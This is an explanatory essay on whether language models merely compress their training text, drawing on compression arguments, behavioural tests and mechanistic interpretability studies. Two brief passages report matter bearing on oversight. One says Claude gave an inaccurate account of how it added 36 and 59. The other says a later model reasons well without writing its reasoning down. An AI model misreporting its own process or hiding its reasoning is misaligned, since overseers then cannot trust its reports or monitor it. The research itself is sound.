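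Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. His play is brilliant, but it is no evidence of his own ability. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

No real computer could hold Block's list. Suppose the other person has only ten possible remarks at each turn, and the machine stores a 100-bit reply for each path through the conversation. After 100 turns there are 10¹⁰⁰ paths. Even if every bit were used, a trillion 16-bit parameters could hold the replies for only the first eleven turns.

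This means that Block's machine cannot explain how existing language models converse, though it does not refute his argument, which requires only that the machine is possible in principle. A model that replies sensibly through a long and unusual conversation must construct most of its replies. Block allows for this case, accepting that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems could have intelligence of its own, even though people designed it.

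Block's conclusion also remains relevant to the evidence from models' outputs, because it implies that good answers alone cannot show what kind of process produced them. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes this and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows its lack of intelligence.

### Compression and computation

A model that is a compressed form of its training text may still perform computation. A table of the products of all pairs of numbers below a million has 10¹² entries and takes up about 5 terabytes. A multiplication program a few lines long compresses this table, because it can reproduce every entry, and it can also multiply larger numbers whose products are not in the table.

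Chiang likewise wrote that the best way to compress a file with a million examples of arithmetic is probably to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. Similarly, a program that contains the rule that force equals mass times acceleration could leave out many words when compressing pages about physics. Chiang therefore accepted that compression can involve understanding, but argued that language models had compressed text in a shallower way.

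*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a reply to Chiang on the blog Computational Complexity, instead compares a language model to frozen orange juice concentrate. It treats everything people have written as one random sample of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from the juice, and generating text adds new randomness to what is left. In the storage calculation, the water corresponds to the 2.6 bits per token that even the best model cannot predict. The model could reproduce its training text exactly if those bits were stored separately, but without them it produces other text of the same kind.

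Chiang cited GPT-3's arithmetic as evidence for a shallower kind of compression. GPT-3 almost always added or subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but it was right only about 10% of the time with five-digit numbers. Most of its correct answers do not appear on the web, so it had not simply memorised them. Its mistakes suggested that it did not carry the 1.

A method that adds each column correctly but never carries would get about 9% of five-digit additions right, which is close to GPT-3's score. The other 91% need a carry from at least one of the last four columns. But the same method would get only 55% of two-digit additions right, so GPT-3 must have handled those differently. It may have memorised many of them, since there are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers.

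A model can do arithmetic without a memorised table of answers and still not have learned the correct rules. There are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, and GPT-3 had seen hardly any of their sums. It must therefore have used rules of some kind, but they gave the wrong answer nine times out of ten. A limit on storage favours short rules, but a short rule can be a poor approximation that still reduces the loss. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors. A network that learned this and guessed the middle digits would predict multiplication tables much better than chance while getting almost every long product wrong.

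GPT-3 had ample room for a correct procedure, since transformers with a few thousand parameters or fewer can learn to add ten-digit numbers.

Chiang also argues that ChatGPT would look like a search engine if it quoted web pages word for word, but because it rephrases them, it resembles a student who has understood the material and explains it in her own words. He is right that paraphrase is weak evidence of understanding, since a lossy copy would also produce it. Correct answers that don't paraphrase anything in the training text are better evidence.

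### How far statistics and documents account for the output

Much of a language model's output can be predicted from how often tokens follow short sequences in its training data. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compared transformers with rules based on these frequencies. Some of the rules ignore certain tokens in the sequence. The rules and the model agreed on the most likely next token in 79% of cases on simple children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia.

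These percentages favour the n-gram version because, for each context, Nguyen chose the rule that came closest to the model's own prediction. They show that some rule fits, but not how the model would select it. Even when agreement on single tokens is high, longer texts can differ greatly. If agreement at each token were independent, a 68% rate would produce the same 20 tokens in a row only about once in 2,200 attempts.

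The remaining tokens can be the ones that matter most. In "the sum of 4,512 and 3,879 is 8,391", n-gram statistics may well predict "is", but they don't help predict the answer unless this sum is in the training text.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) investigates which training documents contribute to such answers in two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much a document changed the probability of a given answer. Ruis and colleagues applied this method to 5 million documents and two sets of questions, one factual and one on simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line.

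The most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 37% with the larger one. They contained the answer to 7% of the mathematics questions with the smaller model and none with the larger one. Documents that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to slope questions with different numbers. Many of these documents described a procedure for calculating a slope, such as a formula or code.

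These results suggest that the models learned a method from the training text and applied it to new numbers, rather than taking the answers from the text. However, influence functions are only approximate, and the 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data. An answer could have appeared in a document outside the sample, though this would not explain why the factual answers turned up so much more often.

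### Tests with invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the n-gram version with languages they invented. They described each language's rules in ordinary English and gave no examples of correct output. The rules call for text that is very unlikely under the statistics of English, so a model that relied on those statistics would tend to break them.

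The study tested GPT-4o, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, OLMo 2 with 32 billion and Llama 3 with 70 billion. Llama 3 was a base model, trained only to predict text and not to follow instructions. Qwen3 was run with and without written reasoning. Each model produced 50 outputs per task, and most tasks had three differently worded prompts.

One set of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English. The models wrote an ordinary story, then another ordinary story after seeing a list of the pairs, and finally a story in a new language built from the pairs. If models merely repeat what is in the prompt, the last two stories should contain similar numbers of rare pairs. The table gives the median share of letter pairs that came from the list.

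| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, pairs in the prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3, base model | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

For the first three rows, Zimmerman and colleagues removed text that was not part of the story, such as Qwen3's reasoning. Seeing the pairs had a small effect on most models, but being told to use them had a far larger one. The exception was Llama 3, whose stories in the new language did not differ reliably from those it wrote after only seeing the pairs.

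In another set of tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb to every verb and mark it with the ending -qw. When the instructions also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning, the paired verbs became less similar to each other in every model. Nearby verbs in ordinary English tend to be related, so the models departed from a statistical pattern in response to an instruction about meaning.

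The two hardest tasks were translations with 15 or more rules. In the first, the endings -qw, -jx and -kz marked the past, present and future tenses in one system, and the future, past and present in another. In the second, the correct answer consisted mainly of digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of 0.65 on this second task, where 1 means identical to the correct answer. GPT-4o was next with 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0. Qwen3 with reasoning occasionally produced a perfect translation.

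Zimmerman and colleagues also looked for the tasks in eight large public training sets. They searched for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts. A large n-gram model built from the same data predicted a token from the right answer for only one of twelve versions of the translation prompts.

The tests are good evidence against the n-gram version for models with further training, but weaker evidence against it for models trained only to predict text. The base model showed little sign of following the story rules and none of following the harder translation rules. On the easier translation task, all models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, but a text with roughly the right letters and endings could do the same. The search could not cover the training data of several models because those data are not public. One of the story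 prompts contained a copying error that Zimmerman and colleagues plan to correct in a second part of the study.

Zimmerman and colleagues define the view they reject as the claim that surface patterns, such as which tokens occur together, ultimately explain everything a model does. This claim is narrower than the position of Bender and colleagues, who also make claims about intent and meaning. The results also do not rule out lossy compression, since a model could have compressed many descriptions of grammar into general knowledge of how languages work. Zimmerman and colleagues say they have not demonstrated reasoning.

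The tests do not show that more parameters help. Across the five sets of results, performance fell slightly as parameter count rose, but that correlation is based on very few models and an unofficial figure for GPT-4o. The two versions of Qwen3 are a better comparison because they have the same parameters. On the hardest translation task, the version with written reasoning scored at least ten times as high as the one without.

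### Learning from strings

Many linguists have a more general reason for doubting that language models learn anything deeper than statistics. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, call it the "String Statistics Strawman". These linguists argue that Noam Chomsky showed in 1957 that language has a structure that statistics about strings of words cannot capture. They conclude that language models cannot capture that structure either, because the models learn from strings of words.

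Futrell and Mahowald reply that what a system learns from does not limit what it can represent. Children learn to speak from sounds, but nobody concludes that they can only represent patterns of sound. Chomsky's argument was about simple models that predict each word from the few before it. Futrell and Mahowald say that applying it to current models is like arguing from the Wright brothers' early flights that jets cannot cross the Atlantic.

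Futrell and Mahowald give an example showing that the training text does not determine which rule a network learns. To turn "The bird that can sing is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A network that sees only simpler sentences could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the one in the main clause. Both rules turn "The bird is hungry" into "Is the bird hungry?", but only the second works for the longer sentence. They report that recurrent networks learned the wrong rule in a 2018 study, while a 2025 study obtained the right one using the same data and a different training objective.

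The two networks had the same text to summarise, so the difference came from how they learned. Futrell and Mahowald present this as a reason to investigate what each model has learned instead of inferring it from the training data. They accept that models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and do not always generalise as people do. They also rely on studies that examined and changed the internal values of networks, because such studies can distinguish between rules that produce the same output.

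### Training on outcomes

The 2021 debate was about models that learned only by predicting text. Developers now train their leading models further with reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The program can check mathematics by comparing the final answer with the correct one or verifying a proof, and it can check code by running tests.

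In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges points out that Bender and colleagues defined a language model as a system trained to predict strings, so models trained in other ways fall outside their definition. The parrot argument rests on an earlier paper by Bender and Koller, which accepted that a model could partly learn the meaning of computer code from text that includes tests of the code. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) consider the parrot metaphor apt for early models but outdated for those that write out their reasoning, test it and revise it. They still expect such reasoning to be brittle, because the models lack common sense and experience of the world.

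A check that returns only right or wrong supplies at most one bit of information per attempt. Reinforcement learning therefore adds little information compared with trillions of tokens of text. It mainly changes how often, and in what order, the model uses the methods it already has. But the model learns from its own attempts, and a successful attempt can contain steps that no person has written down, so a model trained in this way is no longer a summary of human text alone.

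Chiang proposed a related test, writing that the analogy with lossy compression would no longer apply once models produced output as good as their input, so that developers could train new models on it. Developers now train models on other models' output. In 2025, for example, DeepSeek trained smaller models on worked solutions that its R1 model had written. But it kept only solutions with correct answers. This selection adds information that R1's raw output lacks, so the example does not fully meet Chiang's condition.

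### New proofs

On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures of mathematical analysis, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. By the next day there was a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI announced the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

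Mathematicians had tried to prove the conjecture for 35 years, so the training text is extremely unlikely to have contained a proof. This rules out copying and lookup as explanations of the result. Short-sequence statistics are not a plausible explanation either, because a single wrong step makes a long proof fail, however typical the wording. Nor is the simple picture of a blurry copy, which predicts text that looks right but contains errors like the photocopier's, whereas the final proof has no errors, whatever mistakes the models made along the way.

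A month earlier, Gebru and Bender (2026) had argued in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* that recent mathematical results from AI companies were less novel than they first appeared. A Lean check does not address this objection, because it shows that a proof is correct, not that it is original. The evidence for originality here is that the problem was famous and still open. But the proof may depend heavily on methods the models learned from published mathematics, as most proofs by people do.

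A new proof also does not require more information than the training text contains. The axioms of mathematics and the rules of logic fit on a few pages, and a short program could use them to list every valid proof in order of length until it reached one of the conjecture. In that sense, the proof was already implicit in those few pages, but the program would take far too long to be useful. The models added computation that found a proof among an enormous number of possible arguments. A system can therefore be a compressed version of its training text and still compute results that nobody has written down.

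The result does not show that a large parameter count made this possible. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its leading models, and they differ from GPT-3 in much more than size. They have trained on more text and on the outcomes of their own attempts, and they can write long chains of thought before answering. More parameters may have helped by storing more mathematics or by making a successful attempt more likely. Measuring their contribution would require giving the same problems to models that differ in size but have the same training, amount of written reasoning and number of attempts.

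## Mechanisms found inside trained networks

Researchers have to examine the values inside a network to find out whether it calculates an answer or looks it up. Anyone who runs a network can record every number it produces on the way to an output, but a large model produces millions of numbers for each token, and none of them has a label. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what these numbers do.

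### Features, traces and interventions

Researchers usually begin by looking for features, which are properties of the input, such as a mention of Texas, that the network represents in its internal values. A feature may correspond to one neuron or to a pattern across many. To identify the feature, researchers collect the texts on which the neuron or pattern is most active and look for what those texts have in common.

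The next step is to trace how one feature affects another. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that each part of a transformer adds its result to the existing vector, so researchers can split that vector into the contributions of all the earlier parts. They can then calculate how much an early feature contributed to a later one, and how much the later feature contributed to the output. Researchers call this circuit tracing, although the circuits are not made of logic gates.

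Finally, researchers suppress a feature or replace it with another, run the rest of the network and check whether the output changes as the trace predicts. This step is necessary because a network can contain information it never uses. For example, a linear probe might detect the length of each word in a model's internal values even if the length has no effect on the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns against concluding too much from the mere presence of information.

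### Addition modulo 113

The best-understood example is a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, so that 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113, or 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

The network has one layer, a width of 128 and 512 neurons, with about 227,000 parameters in total. A table of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits. At the 2 bits per parameter measured in larger models, the network could store about 450,000 bits, enough for the whole table, so lack of space did not force it to find a method.

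The method it learned places the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock. The embedding turns each number a into the values of several pairs of waves:

cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113)

Here k is the frequency, the number of times the wave repeats between 0 and 113. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each one, the two values give the position of a on a circle, and adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles. The attention and feed-forward parts do this by multiplying the waves for a and b and combining the products, following an identity from school trigonometry:

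cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

With a similar identity for the sine, the network obtains the waves for a + b without ever representing a + b as an ordinary number. The output matrix then gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = sum over the five frequencies of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

If c is correct, a + b − c is either 0 or 113. Every cosine is then 1, and the score is 5 if all frequencies have equal weight. One frequency would not be enough to pick out the right answer. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112 and a full turn is 113. With all five frequencies, that answer's total is only 1.4.

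Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five made the network perform much worse, while removing all the frequencies outside those five improved its performance.

In about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the training pairs and failed on new ones. The wave method developed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low because the memorised answers still dominated the output. By about pass 14,000 the memorised answers had largely disappeared, and accuracy on new pairs had risen sharply. Although the rise looked sudden, Nanda and colleagues could follow the gradual change behind it by calculating the loss with only the five frequencies, and again without them.

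Training also penalised large parameters, which caused the network to shift from memorisation to the wave method. Both methods fit the training pairs, but the wave method does so with smaller parameters.

The network has learned an algorithm rather than a table, because the same five pairs of waves produce every answer. Changing one frequency affects the answers to all 12,769 problems, including the 70% left out of training, whereas changing one table entry would affect only one answer.

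Similar networks can learn different algorithms for the same task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) describes small networks that do modular addition by averaging the two numbers' positions on each of several circles instead of adding their angles. Neither the task nor the number of parameters determines which method a network learns.

### Tracing a large language model

A language model is far too large for such a complete account. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced parts of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model's neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for its feed-forward parts with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each prompt, they drew a graph of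 how these features affected each other and the output.

Each graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the real one. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the corresponding features in Claude itself. The method takes the attention weights as given, so it does not explain why the model moved information from one position to another. The researchers report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Three of the successful cases show different kinds of computation within a single forward pass.

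In one case, the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely. Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", as expected if the state is an intermediate step. The graph also has a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step method.

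Two-step recall reduces how much a model has to store, but it requires extra depth. Suppose a model stores which of 50 states each of 1,000 cities is in, and 20 facts about each state, for a total of 2,000 facts. To answer questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing this city?" directly, it would have to store all 20 state facts for each city, which is 20,000 entries.

In another case, Claude completed a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" by ending the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, although a model that writes one token at a time could leave the rhyme until the last word. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the second line ended with "habit", and when they activated a feature for "green" instead, it ended with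 "green". The same change at other positions had no effect on the last word. They found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the replacement missed some of the features.

The third case was the sum 36 + 59. One path in the model estimated the size of the answer, while another used features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to determine that the last digit is 5. Together they gave 95. Replacing the features for the final digits with those for another pair changed the last digit of the answer to match. When a user asked how the model had worked out the sum, the model's reply described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. This matched how people explain addition in writing but not the computation shown in the graph.

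These interventions are stronger evidence than correct answers alone, but they do not confirm every link in a graph. A feature can influence the output through a route the graph leaves out. Some replacements worked only when Lindsey and colleagues made the new feature unusually strong, and in most of these the new feature represented something other than a US state. The cases prove that the model contains multi-step computations, but they do not show how common those computations are.

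More recent work suggests that a small part of a model's internal activity is especially important for reasoning that the model does not write down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a set of patterns in Claude, each linked to a word, that can be active even when Claude does not write that word. Anthropic calls this set the J-space, after the Jacobian, which measures how much each output of a calculation changes when an input changes slightly. The patterns change when a user tells Claude to think about something, and Claude's reports about its thinking match them. When Anthropic blocked the patterns, Claude could still interact normally but lost higher-order functions. This arrangement developed during training without anyone designing it.

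Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning in the chain of thought. Lindsey also reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand models completely to developing methods that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

### More features than neurons

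Lindsey and colleagues needed a replacement model because of superposition, a widely held theory that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons by letting the features share them. If the theory is right, the number of neurons is a poor estimate of how many features a network can represent.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. Suppose each concept is a direction in the plane, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart, and the neurons can take negative values. Three of the five might be:

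| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |

To read a concept, a later layer multiplies the two neurons' values by the numbers in that concept's row and adds the results. If only "dog" is active, the result is 1 for "dog", 0.31 for "apple" and −0.81 for "heart", so a threshold of 0.5 picks out the right concept. But if "dog" and "heart" are active together, the neurons' values are 0.19 and 0.59, and the result is 0.62 for "apple" and 0.19 for both "dog" and "heart". The layer then detects "apple", which is absent, and misses the two concepts that are present. Superposition therefore works only if few of the concepts are active at once.

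Interference becomes much weaker with more dimensions. In two dimensions, only two directions can be perpendicular to each other, but in thousands of dimensions almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. At GPT-3's width of 12,288, the typical overlap between two random directions is about 0.009, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. A standard probability bound shows that more than ten trillion directions can fit in this width with no two overlapping by more than 0.1. The number of features a vector can represent in this way grows exponentially with its width.

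### Computing with features takes more room

Representing a feature is of little use unless the network can also compute with it. In the Dallas example, the model has to detect that "Texas" and "capital" are both active, and it must do the same for a huge number of other combinations. Micah Adler and Nir Shavit (2024) studied the cost of such operations in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They proved that for a broad class of tasks, a network that computes m output features needs at least

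√(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters

up to constant factors. One such task is to take many pairs of input features and determine for each pair whether both are active. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that do this with about √m × log m neurons and m × (log m)² parameters, so the lower bounds are close to the best possible. Merely representing m features can take as few as log m neurons, again up to a constant factor.

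The table shows how these quantities grow, with logarithms to base 2 and every constant factor set to 1. The true constants could change the individual figures considerably.

| Features | Neurons to represent them | Neurons to compute them, lower bound | Neurons to compute them, by construction | Parameters to compute them, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 320 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 20 | 4,500 | 20,000 | 20 million |
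| 1 billion | 30 | 170,000 | 950,000 | 30 billion |

The lower bound follows from the same kind of counting that limits the number of functions a network can express. A million features can be arranged in a million factorial orders, so specifying one order takes about 18.5 million bits. If each parameter has a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to m log m, where m is the number of features. Two layers of n neurons have about n² parameters between them, so n must be at least about the square root of the number of parameters needed. Representing the features avoids this requirement because random directions are good enough for any set of features, whereas the parameters that compute with them have to specify which features map to which.

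Later versions of the paper also state the result as a limit of about n²/log n on the number of features a network with n neurons can compute. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of the number of features a network computes. This is a strict limit for a theory in which each neuron can help compute many features at once, since features can greatly outnumber neurons but not parameters.

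The bounds apply to tasks where the connections between features can be arbitrary. If the connections follow a rule, a network may need far fewer parameters. For example, a short program can describe how to reverse the order of a million features. The upper bound also depends on the inputs being sparse, meaning that few features are active at the same time.

### What single neurons do

The theory of superposition shows what networks could do, but researchers disagree about how much trained networks use superposition. The main evidence that they use it was that many neurons respond to apparently unrelated inputs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find one of the best-known examples of superposition, in the early image-recognition network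 InceptionV1.

InceptionV1 has a famous neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now holds that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. He attributes much of what is still confusing in the network's later layers to flaws in its architecture. He found that 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in a network with a better architecture but the same size and training data.

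Cammarata then trained versions of this improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular cars. This suggests that more parameters allow finer distinctions. The smaller networks did not have more mixed neurons, although they should if a lack of neurons forces unrelated features to share them.

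Neurons in current language models can have positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% are not yet understood. He calls the estimate preliminary and notes that it depends on which weak activations are counted and on what qualifies as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as a single job that grew by association, but someone who looked only at the final list of inputs might think they were unrelated.

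The essay attracted enthusiasm and criticism. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. The 90% estimate and Hilton's figure could both be right, because knowing each neuron's main function is very different from knowing how millions of neurons work together.

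In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provided more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most of its neurons had either one role or one that was far more important than the others, though some had several distinct roles. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and a judge model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The predictions were 95% accurate, but this was a fairly easy test because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

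*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the model's vectors. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is active for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have almost nothing in common, but the neuron makes the token "John" more likely in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled at Anthropic, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs can therefore have an output that looks simple.

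In tests of how models store facts, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so no single neuron contained the fact. But most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to it, which suggests that researchers can work out a fact stored across many neurons by examining them individually.

Tracing also works directly on neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. They also traced how a model goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented particular steps, such as the first, and changing those neurons changed the answer. The evidence for intermediate steps therefore does not depend on features created by training a second network.

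### How many operations fit in a network

These findings lower the estimate of how many separate operations a trained network performs for anyone who had assumed that each neuron does hundreds of unrelated jobs. Each feed-forward part of GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons and about 1.2 billion parameters. With the constant factors in Adler and Shavit's lower bound set to 1, that many parameters could compute up to about 47 million features. If each pole of each neuron had exactly one job, they would compute only about 98,000, nearly 500 times fewer.

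The lower figure does not limit what the network can represent. Adler and Shavit's bounds apply to the best possible parameter settings, so a study of trained neurons cannot change them. Neurons also act in combination, as Shone and Dunlap's results on facts show, so counting the jobs of individual neurons misses what they compute together.

A neuron with one job can still contain a lot of information. A neuron in GPT-3 has 24,576 parameters, half of which determine what activates it and half what it adds to its layer's output. At 2 bits per parameter, they could store about 49,000 bits. A label such as "Titanic" describes the neuron's main role but leaves out most of this detail, such as how strongly each related word activates it and how it changes the probability of every possible next token. Measurements of knowledge capacity therefore remain valid whether neurons have one job or several.

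Even if every neuron had a single function, the rest of the model would still have superposition. GPT-3's 4.7 million neurons all add their results to vectors of only 12,288 numbers, so the directions of these additions must overlap.

A more direct way to study operations is to count the neurons a model needs for each token. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss to compare 23 open models of different sizes. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed per token still rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. That increase was smaller than the 100-fold increase in parameters, from 270 million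 to 27 billion.

The same pattern appeared in all four families of ordinary models that inneratom-ai tested, though the increase varied from 1.4-fold to about 20-fold over different ranges of size. Larger models seem to use more of these small operations for each token, as well as having more to choose from. The counts depend on the permitted loss and on which neurons are included. Tigges and colleagues left out an expert that is active for every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, instead of 7.8%.

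## Whether these mechanisms are models of the world or collections of shortcuts

Two taxi drivers can reach the same places by different methods. One knows the street map, while the other has memorised many directions, such as which way to turn at a particular corner for a particular station. On familiar trips nobody could tell them apart, but when a road closure blocks the usual route, only the first can work out another.

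Some researchers think that trained networks often learn a world model, an internal state that tracks the system behind the data, such as the position of a taxi or the discs on a board. Others think that networks mostly learn shortcuts, narrow rules that each give right answers on some familiar inputs. A network with a world model should answer new questions about the same system correctly, and editing its internal state should change its answers to match. A network with only shortcuts should fail on inputs its rules don't cover, even if it is almost always right on ordinary ones.

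### The board inside an Othello network

In the board game Othello, a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between a new disc and one already on the board, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer with about 25 million parameters to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, never a board, but its top prediction was legal 99.99% of the time. The network was too small to store the games. Even at one bit per move, they contain about 1.2 billion bits, and at 3.6 bits per parameter the network could hold about 90 million. When Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still 0.02%.

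They then trained probes to read the board from the network's internal values. A small two-layer probe misjudged 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Linear probes misjudged at least 20%, which suggested that the network had no simple representation of the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network records each disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is, rather than as black or white, the labels used to train the earlier probes. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, linear probes were over 99% accurate.

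To check whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues changed its internal values until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 cases, while the network's original predictions, scored against the same edited boards, averaged 2.68. Another 1,000 cases used edited boards that no legal game can reach, so remembered sequences of moves could not have helped, and the average was 0.06 errors.

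The network seems to work out the board with many local rules. One neuron, for example, is active when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule ignores the colours of the discs, so other parts of the network must correct it when it is wrong. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that decision trees of at most four questions about the board described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well.

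Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons that detect a particular pattern on the board. For squares away from the centre, this reduced the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% of cases where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but the network can also find the same moves in other ways. Some of its circuits also pass information about changed discs from move to move without following such rules.

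The Othello network thus has a world model and computes it largely with narrow rules. A list of such rules can cover every legal move. A move is legal if some line from the chosen square runs through one or more of the opponent's discs to one of the player's own. There are 960 such patterns across all playable squares, directions and lengths, fewer than the number of neurons in one layer. A network that represented the board and detected all 960 would always identify the legal moves correctly. But it would not work on a larger board, whereas a short program for the same rule works on a board of any size.

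### Arithmetic with ranges and remainders

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for rules in four language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They used problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token and the model answers in one forward pass. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to account for most of the model's performance on these problems.

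Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the important neurons to simple patterns. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even or lies in a certain range. Many of the neurons slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit their pattern, and the model chooses the answer with the highest score.

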